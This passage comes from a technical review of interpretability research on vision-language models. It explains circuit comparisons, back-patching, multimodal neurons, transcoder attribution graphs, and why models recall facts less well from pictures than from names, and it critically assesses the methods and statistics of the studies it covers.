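To compare what the components do, the researchers swapped parts of the circuits. For example, they replaced the text circuit's query components with the picture circuit's and measured faithfulness on text prompts. The swap changes only which components keep their ordinary values while the rest receive counterfactual ones. It does not copy activations from a picture run into a text run.

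Exchanging the query or answer components had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data components lowered it to about the level of randomly chosen components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the two circuits are mostly interchangeable once the model reaches the question, but process the data differently. The exchange shows that either set of query components is enough for the task, although the two sets could still do the calculation differently.

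The difference at the data positions matters for factual recall. Geva and colleagues found that a text-only model retrieves attributes related to a subject at the positions that contain the subject's name. The data positions contain that name in the text version but only visual tokens in the picture version.

Studies disagree about how much text and images share attention heads, probably because the studies use different tasks and rankings. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how well they find one image among several, then by how well they find a number in a long prompt. The top head for images ranked 118th for text, the top head for text ranked 137th for images, and no head was in the top ten for both. The paper warns that the two tests also differed in target size and in how they scored attention. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) used questions about long documents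 and found that text and images shared most retrieval heads, although some of the highest-ranked heads were specific to one format.

### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues next investigated why the model processes pictures less accurately. At each layer, they compared every visual token with the tokens of the matching text and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The average similarity rose slowly and peaked in later layers, after much of the visual information had moved to the question's tokens. They reasoned that the visual vectors from later layers might be more useful if the question's tokens could attend to them in earlier layers.

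Back-patching tests this idea without further training:

1. The researchers run the model on a picture and a question, and save the vectors at every visual token from one, three or five neighbouring layers.
2. They run the same prompt again. When it reaches an earlier group of layers, they replace the visual tokens' vectors with the saved ones.
3. The model continues as usual from there, so the question's tokens attend to the replaced vectors.

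For factual recall in Gemma-3, the best setting was to copy a group of five layers centred on layer 34 into a group centred on layer 20. The visual tokens therefore passed through some of the same layers twice.

Across the five tasks and three models, back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's accuracy on sentiment rose by 17.8 points, and without that result the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard dataset. Repeating the procedure within a run almost always lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to vectors becoming less like those the model learned to process.

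The reported gains from back-patching may be too high because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and chose the best for each task. They describe using separate prompts for finding and checking circuits, but not for choosing and testing back-patching settings. Some reported settings also fall outside the search they describe, which copied from the second half of the model's layers into the first half. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL, the best setting copied from layer 11 to layer 6, both in the first half of the model's 28 layers.

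Back-patching helped factual recall very little:

| Model | Gap between text and pictures | Gain from back-patching | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.4 points | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 38.4 points | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.2 points | 1.8 points | 13% |

Qwen2-VL's gain is about four more correct answers on 1,265 picture questions, which could easily be chance after a search over so many settings. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need better processing at the query positions to identify the person or place.

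It is also unclear why back-patching works when it does. To test whether the extra computation was responsible, the researchers also applied it to text prompts, which gained less than image prompts in about 79% of cases. In factual recall, however, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3 gained more on text prompts in over half of the comparisons. Text prompts also often had less room to improve. Both models already solved about 99% of the arithmetic problems in text, so a small gain there does not rule out a benefit from extra computation.

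The late-alignment explanation has a problem similar to that of Venhoff and colleagues' study. Nikankin and colleagues compared visual and text vectors from the same layer, but Krojer and colleagues later found that early visual vectors already resemble text vectors from deeper layers. Back-patching could still help by giving the visual tokens more processing, even if they can be matched to words from the start.

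Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, question whether visual vectors change much across layers. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, they copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The resulting change in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), averaged 0.20 when they copied the visual tokens and 34.23 when they copied the text tokens.

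Back-patching could not help if visual vectors stayed the same throughout the model. The low divergence may only mean that the answer no longer depends on visual tokens by layer 15, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found for the later layers of a LLaVA model. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied the early visual vectors into the middle layers, the divergence rose to 0.89. This fits the idea that the vectors change and that the model uses them mainly before the final layers.

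### Neurons that respond to pictures

Some researchers have tried to interpret individual neurons within circuits. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model trained only on text has neurons that respond to pictures. They connected GPT-J to BEIT, a vision encoder trained on images without any text. They trained only a single matrix to connect the two, so neither model had learned from the other's kind of data.

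They scored each neuron's contribution to a word in the caption as follows:

g(k, c) = Z(k) · ∂y(c)/∂Z(k)

Z(k) is the value of neuron k at an image patch before the activation function, and y(c) is the logit of word c. The score is high when the neuron's value is large and a small change in it would strongly affect the word's logit. A neuron with a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, while one with a value of 5 and a derivative of 0.05 scores 0.25.

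The researchers then converted the vector that each high-scoring neuron adds to the residual stream into a list of words. For about half of these neurons, the lists were mostly recognisable English words. The list for one neuron in layer 14 included "horses", "racing" and "ponies", and that neuron was most active at the parts of pictures that showed horses. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

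Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the caption word by an average of 80%, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. The top-scoring neurons therefore matter for the caption, but 6,400 is a lot for one word, about 1.4% of the MLP neurons in GPT-J. This means a single "horse neuron" is only a small part of how the model produces "horse".

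Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used a score that needs no gradient:

s(i, t) = o(i) · (w(i) · u(t))

Here o(i) is the neuron's activation at the last position, w(i) is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and u(t) is the row of the output matrix for token t. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the highest-scoring neurons were mostly in higher layers.

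The two studies scored neurons differently, which may explain much of why they found them in different layers. Schwettmann and colleagues used a gradient-based score, measured at the image patches, that includes effects passing through later layers. Pan and colleagues measured only what a neuron adds directly to the output at the last position. An early neuron that helps later layers recognise a horse could therefore score high on the first measure and low on the second. Pan and colleagues also used the neurons they found to edit words in captions.

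Later work looked for specialised neurons. *MMNeuron* (2024) searched for neurons specific to particular visual domains, following studies of language-specific neurons. *MINER* (2024) combined each neuron's importance scores across many examples of each modality, and found that switching off the highest-scoring neurons reduced performance.

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons shared by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on maths problems. They counted a neuron if switching it off changed the model's output vector by more than a set amount on every problem. Of the 6,312 neurons counted in either model, 4,703 (74.5%) were counted in both.

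This is compatible with the 18% overlap between circuits, because Cui and colleagues measured overlap differently. They compared two models, counted rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, and ignored positions. Their inputs also contained each model's written solution, so both models were processing a lot of text. Switching off the shared neurons reduced accuracy on MathVista, a visual maths benchmark, to zero in three multimodal models, while switching off random neurons reduced it less. The researchers see this as evidence that the shared neurons are specific to reasoning. But a score of exactly zero could also mean the models could no longer produce usable answers of any kind.

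### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, replaced neurons with features that are easier to interpret. For each of the 34 layers in Gemma-3-4B's backbone, they trained a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input:

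z(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec · z(x) + b_dec

The entries of z are the features. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned. TopK keeps the 48 most active features and sets the others to zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder reproduces what the MLP layer does to that vector. Researchers can therefore use a transcoder's features to follow a calculation from one layer to the next.

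The copy is imperfect, and researchers measure the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean squared error / variance of the MLP output

An attribution graph represents the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output as a separate error node. A difference of zero would mean that the transcoder reproduced the MLP output exactly.

The other nodes are the input vectors, the active features and the possible output tokens. A link from source s to target t has a strength of:

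A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s → t) is how much the target's input changes when that activation increases by one. To calculate w, the researchers hold attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their values for that prompt. The contributions from all the links into a target then add up exactly to its input. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Mars" feature, it contributes 1.2. If the other links contribute 0.9 and −0.2, the "Mars" feature's input is 1.9.

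Holding attention fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but it prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to a given visual token. The graph can still show that attention moved information from that token to the last position.

### From a photograph of Mars to the word "Mars"

In one example, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". The graph they published has four main stages:

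1. The visual tokens activate features that respond to pictures of planets in general.
2. Those features activate more specific ones for the appearance of Mars.
3. In the higher layers, these lead to a feature that responds both to pictures of Mars and to the word.
4. This combined feature makes the largest contribution to the output "Mars".

The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association. More generally, they found features that combine visual and verbal meaning only from about layer 20 onward. This fits the near-zero overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found at the data positions, though Yang and colleagues studied a smaller version of Gemma-3.

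The start of the graph is less precise than a path from a single patch would be. The encoder divides the picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 visual tokens, which the backbone lets attend to one another in both directions. The researchers mapped the encoder's attention to see what each token represents, but they report that the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. People then labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand. The four stages therefore simplify a graph that can contain thousands of features.

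To test the graph, the researchers traced the same prompt with a picture of Earth. They then reran it with the picture of Mars, suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the visual features they had found for Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but the researchers used a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. They also judged the results by inspection and did not report how often such swaps work.

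The same method explained an error less completely. The model was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The graph linked the picture to features that combine the appearance of a hand with the number five, and then to the answer "5". The researchers found no feature for six objects. The encoder may not have represented the sixth finger clearly, or the backbone may not have used that information, and the graph does not show which.

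### Testing the method on captions and hallucinations

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained new transcoders for the same model. Their best setting left an average of 4.9% of the variance in a layer unexplained, compared with 4.8% for a sparse autoencoder. These errors can build up when transcoders replace the MLP layers throughout the model, which is one reason to repeat interventions in the original model.

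The researchers used each method to choose the picture patches that contributed most to a word in a caption, then removed up to ten of them. In the examples they present, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the autoencoder's. They do not give an average over more captions, so it is hard to say how consistent the advantage is.

A control experiment paired unrelated pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect, but removing any other patches would probably have had little effect too, because the answer does not depend on the picture. The attribution graphs are more informative. They contained very few links from the picture to the answer, which suggests that the method does not produce spurious visual links when the model does not need the picture.

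Damianos and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Only 4 of 40,960 features responded to a single token, while just over half responded to between 21 and 100. A feature that responds to many tokens could still represent one idea, since "horse" and "pony" are different tokens. Even so, a short label such as "Mars" may leave out much of what a feature responds to.

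Finally, they tested whether the shape of a graph could predict a hallucination, using 150 answers that GPT-5 had labelled as correct or hallucinated. Graphs for hallucinated answers covered slightly shorter distances between tokens (an average of 64.5 positions, versus 69.6) and relied slightly more on their strongest feature. A classifier using five such measures had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guesses in the same test. This is a weak signal from a small sample, and differences in question or answer length could explain some of it.

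## Why is a fact harder to recall from a picture than from a name?

When asked which city the Space Needle is in, a model only has to retrieve "Seattle". If the question shows a photograph of the tower instead of naming it, the model has to identify the tower first. Researchers call this a two-hop problem because the model must identify the entity (a particular person, place or thing) and then retrieve a fact about it.

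Either step can go wrong. The model may mistake the Space Needle for another tower, or it may never have learned which city the tower is in. More puzzlingly, the model may be able to name the tower in a photograph and answer the question when it includes the name, but answer incorrectly when the photograph replaces the name. Researchers studying this third failure have to rule out the first two.

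### Testing only what the model can name

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a dataset for comparing how well models recall facts from pictures and from names. Of its 15,395 entity–image pairs, 63.6% show celebrities, 18% landmarks, 14.6% paintings and 3.8% brand logos. The researchers chose popular entities and used templates to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions. For example, they asked "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and, with his photograph, "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"

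The researchers first asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked about those entities both by picture and by name.

| Model | Entities named | Accuracy from picture | Accuracy from name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
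| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

The models are harder to compare because each answered questions about a different set of entities. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 6% of the subjects in PopVQA, and 37% of those were logos. Logos often contain the brand's name, so some of these pictures included the written name. LLaVA still did 16.2 points worse when the question used a logo instead of the brand's name. The gap for landmarks was 22.2 points.

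Qwen2-VL's gap is small on average because its results varied widely by subject. The model scored 12.5 points lower with pictures of celebrities than with their names, but 16.8 points higher with pictures of paintings. Without the paintings, its gap would be about 7 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that seeing a painting helps the model make a better guess. Photographs can also contain clues to the answer, such as a French team shirt that suggests which language an athlete speaks. The measured gap may therefore understate how much harder it is to retrieve a fact from a picture.

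When asked for the spouse, parent or child of someone in a picture, the models often named the person in the picture. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models identified the person but had too few layers left to find the relative. Another possible explanation is that the models treated the question as a request to identify the person.

### Does the gap appear in other tests?

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a larger gap in seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. They used pictures of everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. They kept a question only if the model could identify the subject, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless picture. On these questions, the models were right 84.7%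 of the time from the name alone and 42.05% from the picture alone.

The test favours names because it kept only questions the model had already answered correctly with the name present. Some of those answers would have been lucky, which could account for part of the gap, but probably not for a difference of more than 40 points. The gap was largest for arithmetic questions such as "the digit in the image + 17 =". The models solved 98.7% of these when the question gave the digit and 31.3% when they had to read it from the picture, so the problem is not limited to stored facts.

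In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They discarded any picture whose subject the model misidentified, and continued until they had 1,000 valid questions per model. For models with a separate text-only backbone, they gave the backbone the subject's name and compared its answers with the multimodal model's answers from the picture. The table shows some of the results.

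| Model | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from picture | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | −43.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | −36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | −36.4% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | −17.6% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | −13.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | −12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | −6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | −5.2% |
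| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | +8.2% |

The last column gives the change as a percentage of the score from the name. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 11 points, which is 36.7% of the 30 it scored from the name. Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures, but some of the differences are small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss of two points on 1,000 questions could be chance.

For adapter models, this comparison changes the weights as well as the input, because developers usually train the backbone further when they connect it to the encoder. That training might weaken recall from names too. A second problem is that Venhoff and colleagues list Llama 2's chat models as the backbones for LLaVA-1.5, but Liu and colleagues built it on Vicuna, a different model derived from Llama 2. The PopVQA comparison avoids both problems by giving the picture and the name to the same model, and it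 also shows a large gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A model with an average gap of zero can still fail to recall some facts from a picture that it recalls from a name. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 4,863 questions from PopVQA. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases, depending on the model, the model recognised the entity but answered wrongly, then answered correctly when the question included the entity's name. These cases included some from Gemma-3-12B, although its average gap in the other benchmark was zero.

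The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers 10 questions correctly only from the name and 10 others only from the picture. The average gap in accuracy is zero, but the model still fails to retrieve 10 facts from the picture even though it can retrieve them from the name.

The recognition tests also differed. Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this Mukden Palace?" and used three wrong names as a check, so a model could pass without being able to produce the name. Some of the failures they attribute to recall may therefore be failures to identify the entity. They acknowledge that a model may pass with an idea of the entity that is too coarse to answer a factual question.

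### When does identification happen?

Cohen and colleagues investigated the timing with a form of activation patching they call cross-patching. In one example, the two subjects are the basketball player LeBron James and the Spotify logo.

1. The researchers ask the model to identify the logo, and save the vectors at all the visual tokens from one layer.
2. They ask it to identify LeBron James. When the run reaches the same layer, they replace the vectors at his visual tokens with the saved ones.
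3. The model finishes the run, and the researchers record which subject it names.

If the model names Spotify, its answer came from information that left the visual tokens after the replacement. If it names LeBron James, enough information about him had left those tokens before the replacement to determine the answer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacements up to layer 14 made the model name the new subject in every case. The most common answer switched back to the original subject at layer 20 of 32. In LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP, the switch came at layer 17. With CLIP, it came at layer 24 and was more gradual.

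Attention knockout gave a similar result. LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer name the subjects when the researchers blocked attention from text to the picture throughout the second half of the layers. Blocking it only in the last third had little effect.

These results show when the picture stops affecting the name, but the model may identify the subject earlier. After a replacement at layer 14, every later layer processes the Spotify logo, so information from the logo could overwrite what was already stored about LeBron James in the question's tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the switch as an upper bound. They also tested only naming, and the timing could differ when the model answers a factual question.

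To find out whether the visual tokens contained the subject's identity in earlier layers, the researchers froze the tokens by copying their vectors from one layer into every later layer up to layer 20. The question's tokens could still attend to the picture, but the backbone could not process the visual tokens any further until the freeze ended.

When the researchers froze the visual tokens from the start, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the subjects with SigLIP as its vision encoder, and more than 30% with CLIP. The encoder had therefore supplied enough information to identify these subjects before the backbone processed the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing, and matched the two versions of LLaVA-MORE only when the freeze began at about layer 13.

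The successes are more informative than the failures, because a failure doesn't show that the frozen vector lacks the subject's identity. Each layer was trained on the vectors that normally reach it, so a frozen vector might contain the identity in a form that layer 15 can't use.

### Where does the text model look up the fact?

Venhoff and colleagues compared the layers that models use to recall facts from names and from pictures. They chose three models whose recall drops sharply with pictures (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B) and two whose recall drops little or not at all (Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). They used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each layer's output. Nikankin and colleagues used a similar method for the components of a circuit.

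1. The researchers run the model normally on a question it answers correctly.
2. They run it again with noise added to the tokens that identify the entity. These are the name's tokens in the text model and the visual tokens in the multimodal model.
3. They use KL divergence, L, to measure how much the noise changed the probabilities for the next token.
4. They calculate how quickly L would change as each MLP or attention output changed, and multiply this by the difference between the normal and noisy outputs.

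For one token position and one layer, the score is:

score = |Σ over dimensions d of ∂L/∂H_noisy(d) · (H_normal(d) − H_noisy(d))|

H is the output of the MLP or attention layer. Suppose an output has only two dimensions, the derivatives are −2 and 0.5, and the differences are 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each derivative by its difference and adding the results gives −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so restoring this output should reduce L by about 0.5. The score is 0.5 because the formula takes the absolute value. An output that would increase L by 0.5 gets the same score, so a high score shows that restoring an output should have a large effect on L, but not whether it would reduce L.

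The researchers averaged the scores over 100 correctly answered questions for each model. All the text models had high scores at the name's tokens in early layers and at the last position in middle-to-late layers. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL had the same pattern with pictures, except that the high scores in early layers were at the visual tokens. The three LLaVA models had high scores only at the last position in middle-to-late layers.

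This suggests that the LLaVA models do not use the early lookup that their text backbones use for names. But the early layers could still contribute without producing a peak. The method assumes that L changes roughly in proportion to each output, and an effect spread across 576 visual tokens could be too faint to see. Ko and colleagues restored whole groups of positions directly and did find MLP effects at the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B, in layers 7 to 12.

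### When does the question receive the entity?

Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes to identify the subject from the question's tokens. They used 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, each with a generated factual question. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of the question's tokens and trained a classifier to predict the picture's class from that average. They trained on 20% of the data and tested on the rest.

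In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well in every layer. Attention in those two models seems to carry usable information about the subject to the question almost immediately.

The probes measure when this information reaches the question, which may be later than when the visual tokens first contain it. This helps reconcile the result with the freezing experiment and with Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens resemble meaningful words from the start. The classes were also types of things, whereas most questions about people and landmarks require identifying an individual. A model might recognise early that a picture shows a tower, but only identify it as the Space Needle much later.

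Ashok and colleagues found a related delay in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B using the logit lens at the last position. In successful runs, the probability of the chosen answer rose earlier and ended higher than in failed runs. They describe layers 15 to 25 as responsible for factual answers, and report that answers formed after this range often came from a failure to link the picture to the fact. A less confident model would probably show the same pattern for any kind of error, so the delay alone does not identify the cause.

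Probes that read a model's vectors may be better at predicting errors than at identifying their causes. Probes trained by Ashok and colleagues flagged unreliable answers with more than 92% accuracy. Vo and colleagues used probes to predict whether the model lacked a fact or would recall it if given the name, and their best probe averaged 53.5 on a scale where random guessing scored 49.8.

### Supplying the text model's lookup

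If the LLaVA models miss a lookup that the text model performs in its early layers, giving them the result of that lookup should improve their answers. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues tested this on 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not.

The researchers ran the text model with the entity's name and saved the early MLP outputs at the name's tokens. The LLaVA prompt contains no name, so there is no obvious place to patch these outputs in. The researchers therefore used gradients to estimate how much patching at each possible starting position would move LLaVA towards the text model's answer. They then patched in the saved outputs, starting at the position with the highest estimate.

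This corrected 35% of the errors on average. Patching the same outputs into random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching, which reuses LLaVA's own visual-token vectors from later layers, corrected 13%.

The 35% comes from a test that used only questions LLaVA had answered incorrectly, so patching could only help. On a full set of questions, patching could also make correct answers wrong. The paper's description of the 35% as the share of the accuracy gap recovered is therefore not quite accurate.

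There are several other reasons to think that the figure is too high as a measure of the missing lookup:

- **The text model knew the name.** Its prompt begins by stating the entity, and the MLP outputs at those tokens can contain information about the tower's identity as well as its city. Patching may therefore do some of the identification for LLaVA.
- **The search for a position used the answer.** The text model was right on every test question, so a position that favoured its answer usually also favoured the correct one. In ordinary use, nobody would know the answer in advance.
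- **The researchers reported the best range of layers.** They tried several ranges and chose the one that corrected the most errors, apparently on the same questions.

The random-position test controls for the content of the patch but not for the search. A better control would run the same search with MLP outputs from a different entity's name. If patching in outputs for the Eiffel Tower corrected nearly as many answers about the Space Needle as patching in the Space Needle's own outputs, most of the improvement would come from the search.

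The experiment could also underestimate how many failures a missing lookup causes. The text model and LLaVA have different weights, so LLaVA may be unable to use some of the patched outputs even when they contain the right fact. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that early MLP outputs can help LLaVA answer, but it doesn't establish that a missing lookup causes 35% of its failures.

### Too few layers or the wrong layers?

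Cohen and colleagues propose that the model spends so many layers identifying the subject that too few remain to retrieve the fact. Venhoff and colleagues propose that the layers that look up facts come early, and that the LLaVA models identify the subject only after them. These explanations make different predictions, although Vo and colleagues treat them as the same conclusion because both attribute the difficulty to late recognition.

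Suppose the tower's identity reaches the question's tokens at layer 18 of 32, but the backbone normally looks up facts in layers 4 to 7. If recall fails because too few layers remain, adding 10 more at the end should help. If it fails because the identity arrives after the lookup layers, the added layers will help only if they can look up the same fact.

The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 provide a rough test of whether a shortage of layers explains the drop in recall. The 13B version has 40 layers and the 7B version has 32, but their relative drops on the benchmark were almost the same, at 36.4% and 36.7%. This is evidence against a simple shortage of layers, although the larger model might also need more layers to identify the subject. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in LLaVA-1.6-34B to its depth, but that model was also trained differently from LLaVA-1.5.

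The freezing experiment provides another test of whether the model runs short of layers. Cohen and colleagues separated the entities that LLaVA-MORE could still name when they froze the visual tokens before layer 5 from those that needed later layers. If the model does run short, the gap should be smaller for the first group. The last column, calculated from their results, shows what share of its accuracy with names the model lost with pictures.

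| Encoder | Entities | Accuracy from picture | Accuracy from name | Gap in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 26.0% | 44.2% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP | Late | 19.2% | 34.7% | 15.4 | 45% |
| SigLIP | Early | 23.4% | 41.7% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late | 16.8% | 33.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The early group had a slightly larger gap in percentage points but a slightly smaller loss as a share of its accuracy from names. Most of the gap remained by both measures, which is hard to explain by a shortage of layers alone.

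The result also counts against a simple version of the missed-lookup explanation. If the visual tokens contain the tower's identity before layer 5, the early MLP layers at those tokens could in principle use it to retrieve the city. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity doesn't reach the question early enough. Another possibility is that the visual tokens identify the tower in a form that doesn't trigger retrieval in the early MLP layers, because those layers learned to respond to names.

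Venhoff and colleagues favour this second possibility. They found that in the three LLaVA models, the projection's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.06 to 0.08 with ordinary word vectors, so the two kinds point in almost unrelated directions. But Krojer and colleagues showed that visual vectors can differ from input word vectors and still resemble word vectors from later layers. Such vectors might be useful to later MLP layers but not to the earliest ones.

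The missed-lookup explanation fits more of the evidence, including the early activity in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL and the benefit of patching in early MLP outputs. But the contrast is based on five models that differ in many ways besides how early they recognise a subject. Venhoff and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL's better recall to training on more than 4 trillion tokens, and that training could also have taught its later layers to retrieve facts from pictures.

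Later layers can hold facts too. When Ko and colleagues moved newly learned facts between copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B by copying weights, the largest gains came from MLP layers 8 to 15. So if the model recognises a picture after layer 7, the remaining layers may still be able to supply the answer.

### The conflict over early layers

These findings seem to contradict those of Basu and colleagues, who found the largest effects for LLaVA in MLP layers 1 to 4 and concluded that it retrieves facts earlier than a text model does. Attribution patching gave high scores to early layers in text models but not in LLaVA.

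The studies damaged different parts of the prompt. Basu and colleagues replaced words in the question, so restoring an early layer may only have repaired the question's reference to the photograph. Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the visual tokens and left the question, including that reference, intact.

The most likely way to reconcile the two studies is that layers 1 to 4 help LLaVA process the words that refer to the picture, and later layers retrieve the fact. This is an inference from comparing their methods, and neither study tested it. The probe results support it, because in LLaVA's early layers the question's tokens contained little usable information about the subject.

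Cross-patching also supports the idea that the model identifies a pictured entity after layers 1 to 4. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, swapping in a different subject's visual tokens at layer 14 could still completely change the name the model gave. If layers 1 to 4 had already settled which entity the question was about, the swap should have had less effect.

However, averaging the question's tokens could hide information concentrated in a single word. Tracing the same questions with each kind of damage would be a more direct test.

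Some of the conflict is only about labels, since studies use "early" and "middle" for different parts of the network.

| Study | Label | Layers | What the study associates with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Early | 1–4 of 32 | Retrieving facts about a picture |
| Basu and colleagues | Middle | 4–7 of 32 | Retrieving facts about a name |
| Meng and colleagues | Middle | Around 15 of 48 | Retrieving facts about a name |
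| Cohen and colleagues | Middle | Around 15–20 of 32 | Moving visual information to the text |
| Ashok and colleagues | Mid-to-late | 15–25 of 32 | Producing factual answers |

Venhoff and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues as evidence that early MLP layers retrieve facts, while Ashok and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that middle-to-late layers store them. The text model layers that Basu and colleagues call "middle" may therefore overlap with those where attribution patching found "early" lookup. The studies roughly agree about where a text model begins to retrieve a fact from a name, but disagree about whether LLaVA's first few layers do the same for a picture.

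### Writing the name first

If facts are harder to recall from a picture because the model identifies the subject only in its later layers, the model can avoid the problem by writing the name first. Once it has written "Space Needle", those words become part of the input for the next token, and the early layers can process them as they would any name in a question.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The prompt told the multimodal models to describe the picture, identify the entity and summarise what they knew about it. The text models got a similar prompt that included the name. The figures in the table are percentage points, and a negative gap means the model did better from pictures.

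| Model | Gain from name | Gain from picture | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | −1 | 11 | 17 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 5 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 | 12 | 5 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5 | 15 | 2 | −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 6 | 0 | −5 |

The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B fit the late-recognition explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B also improved more on pictures than on names, even though they had little or no gap between the two to begin with. Reasoning must therefore help with pictures in some other way too, perhaps by making the model examine them more carefully.

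Many newer models reason before answering, even without a special prompt. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about entities in pictures. Another language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged whether the tested model had misidentified the entity. Misidentification accounted for 76.3% of the errors on average. When given the entity's name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

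These averages suggest that naming the entity would fix about 65% of the errors. Identification is therefore the main obstacle in these models. This is compatible with the results of Cohen and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues, who removed misidentified pictures before measuring the gap. A model may also have little trouble recalling the fact once it has written down the right name.

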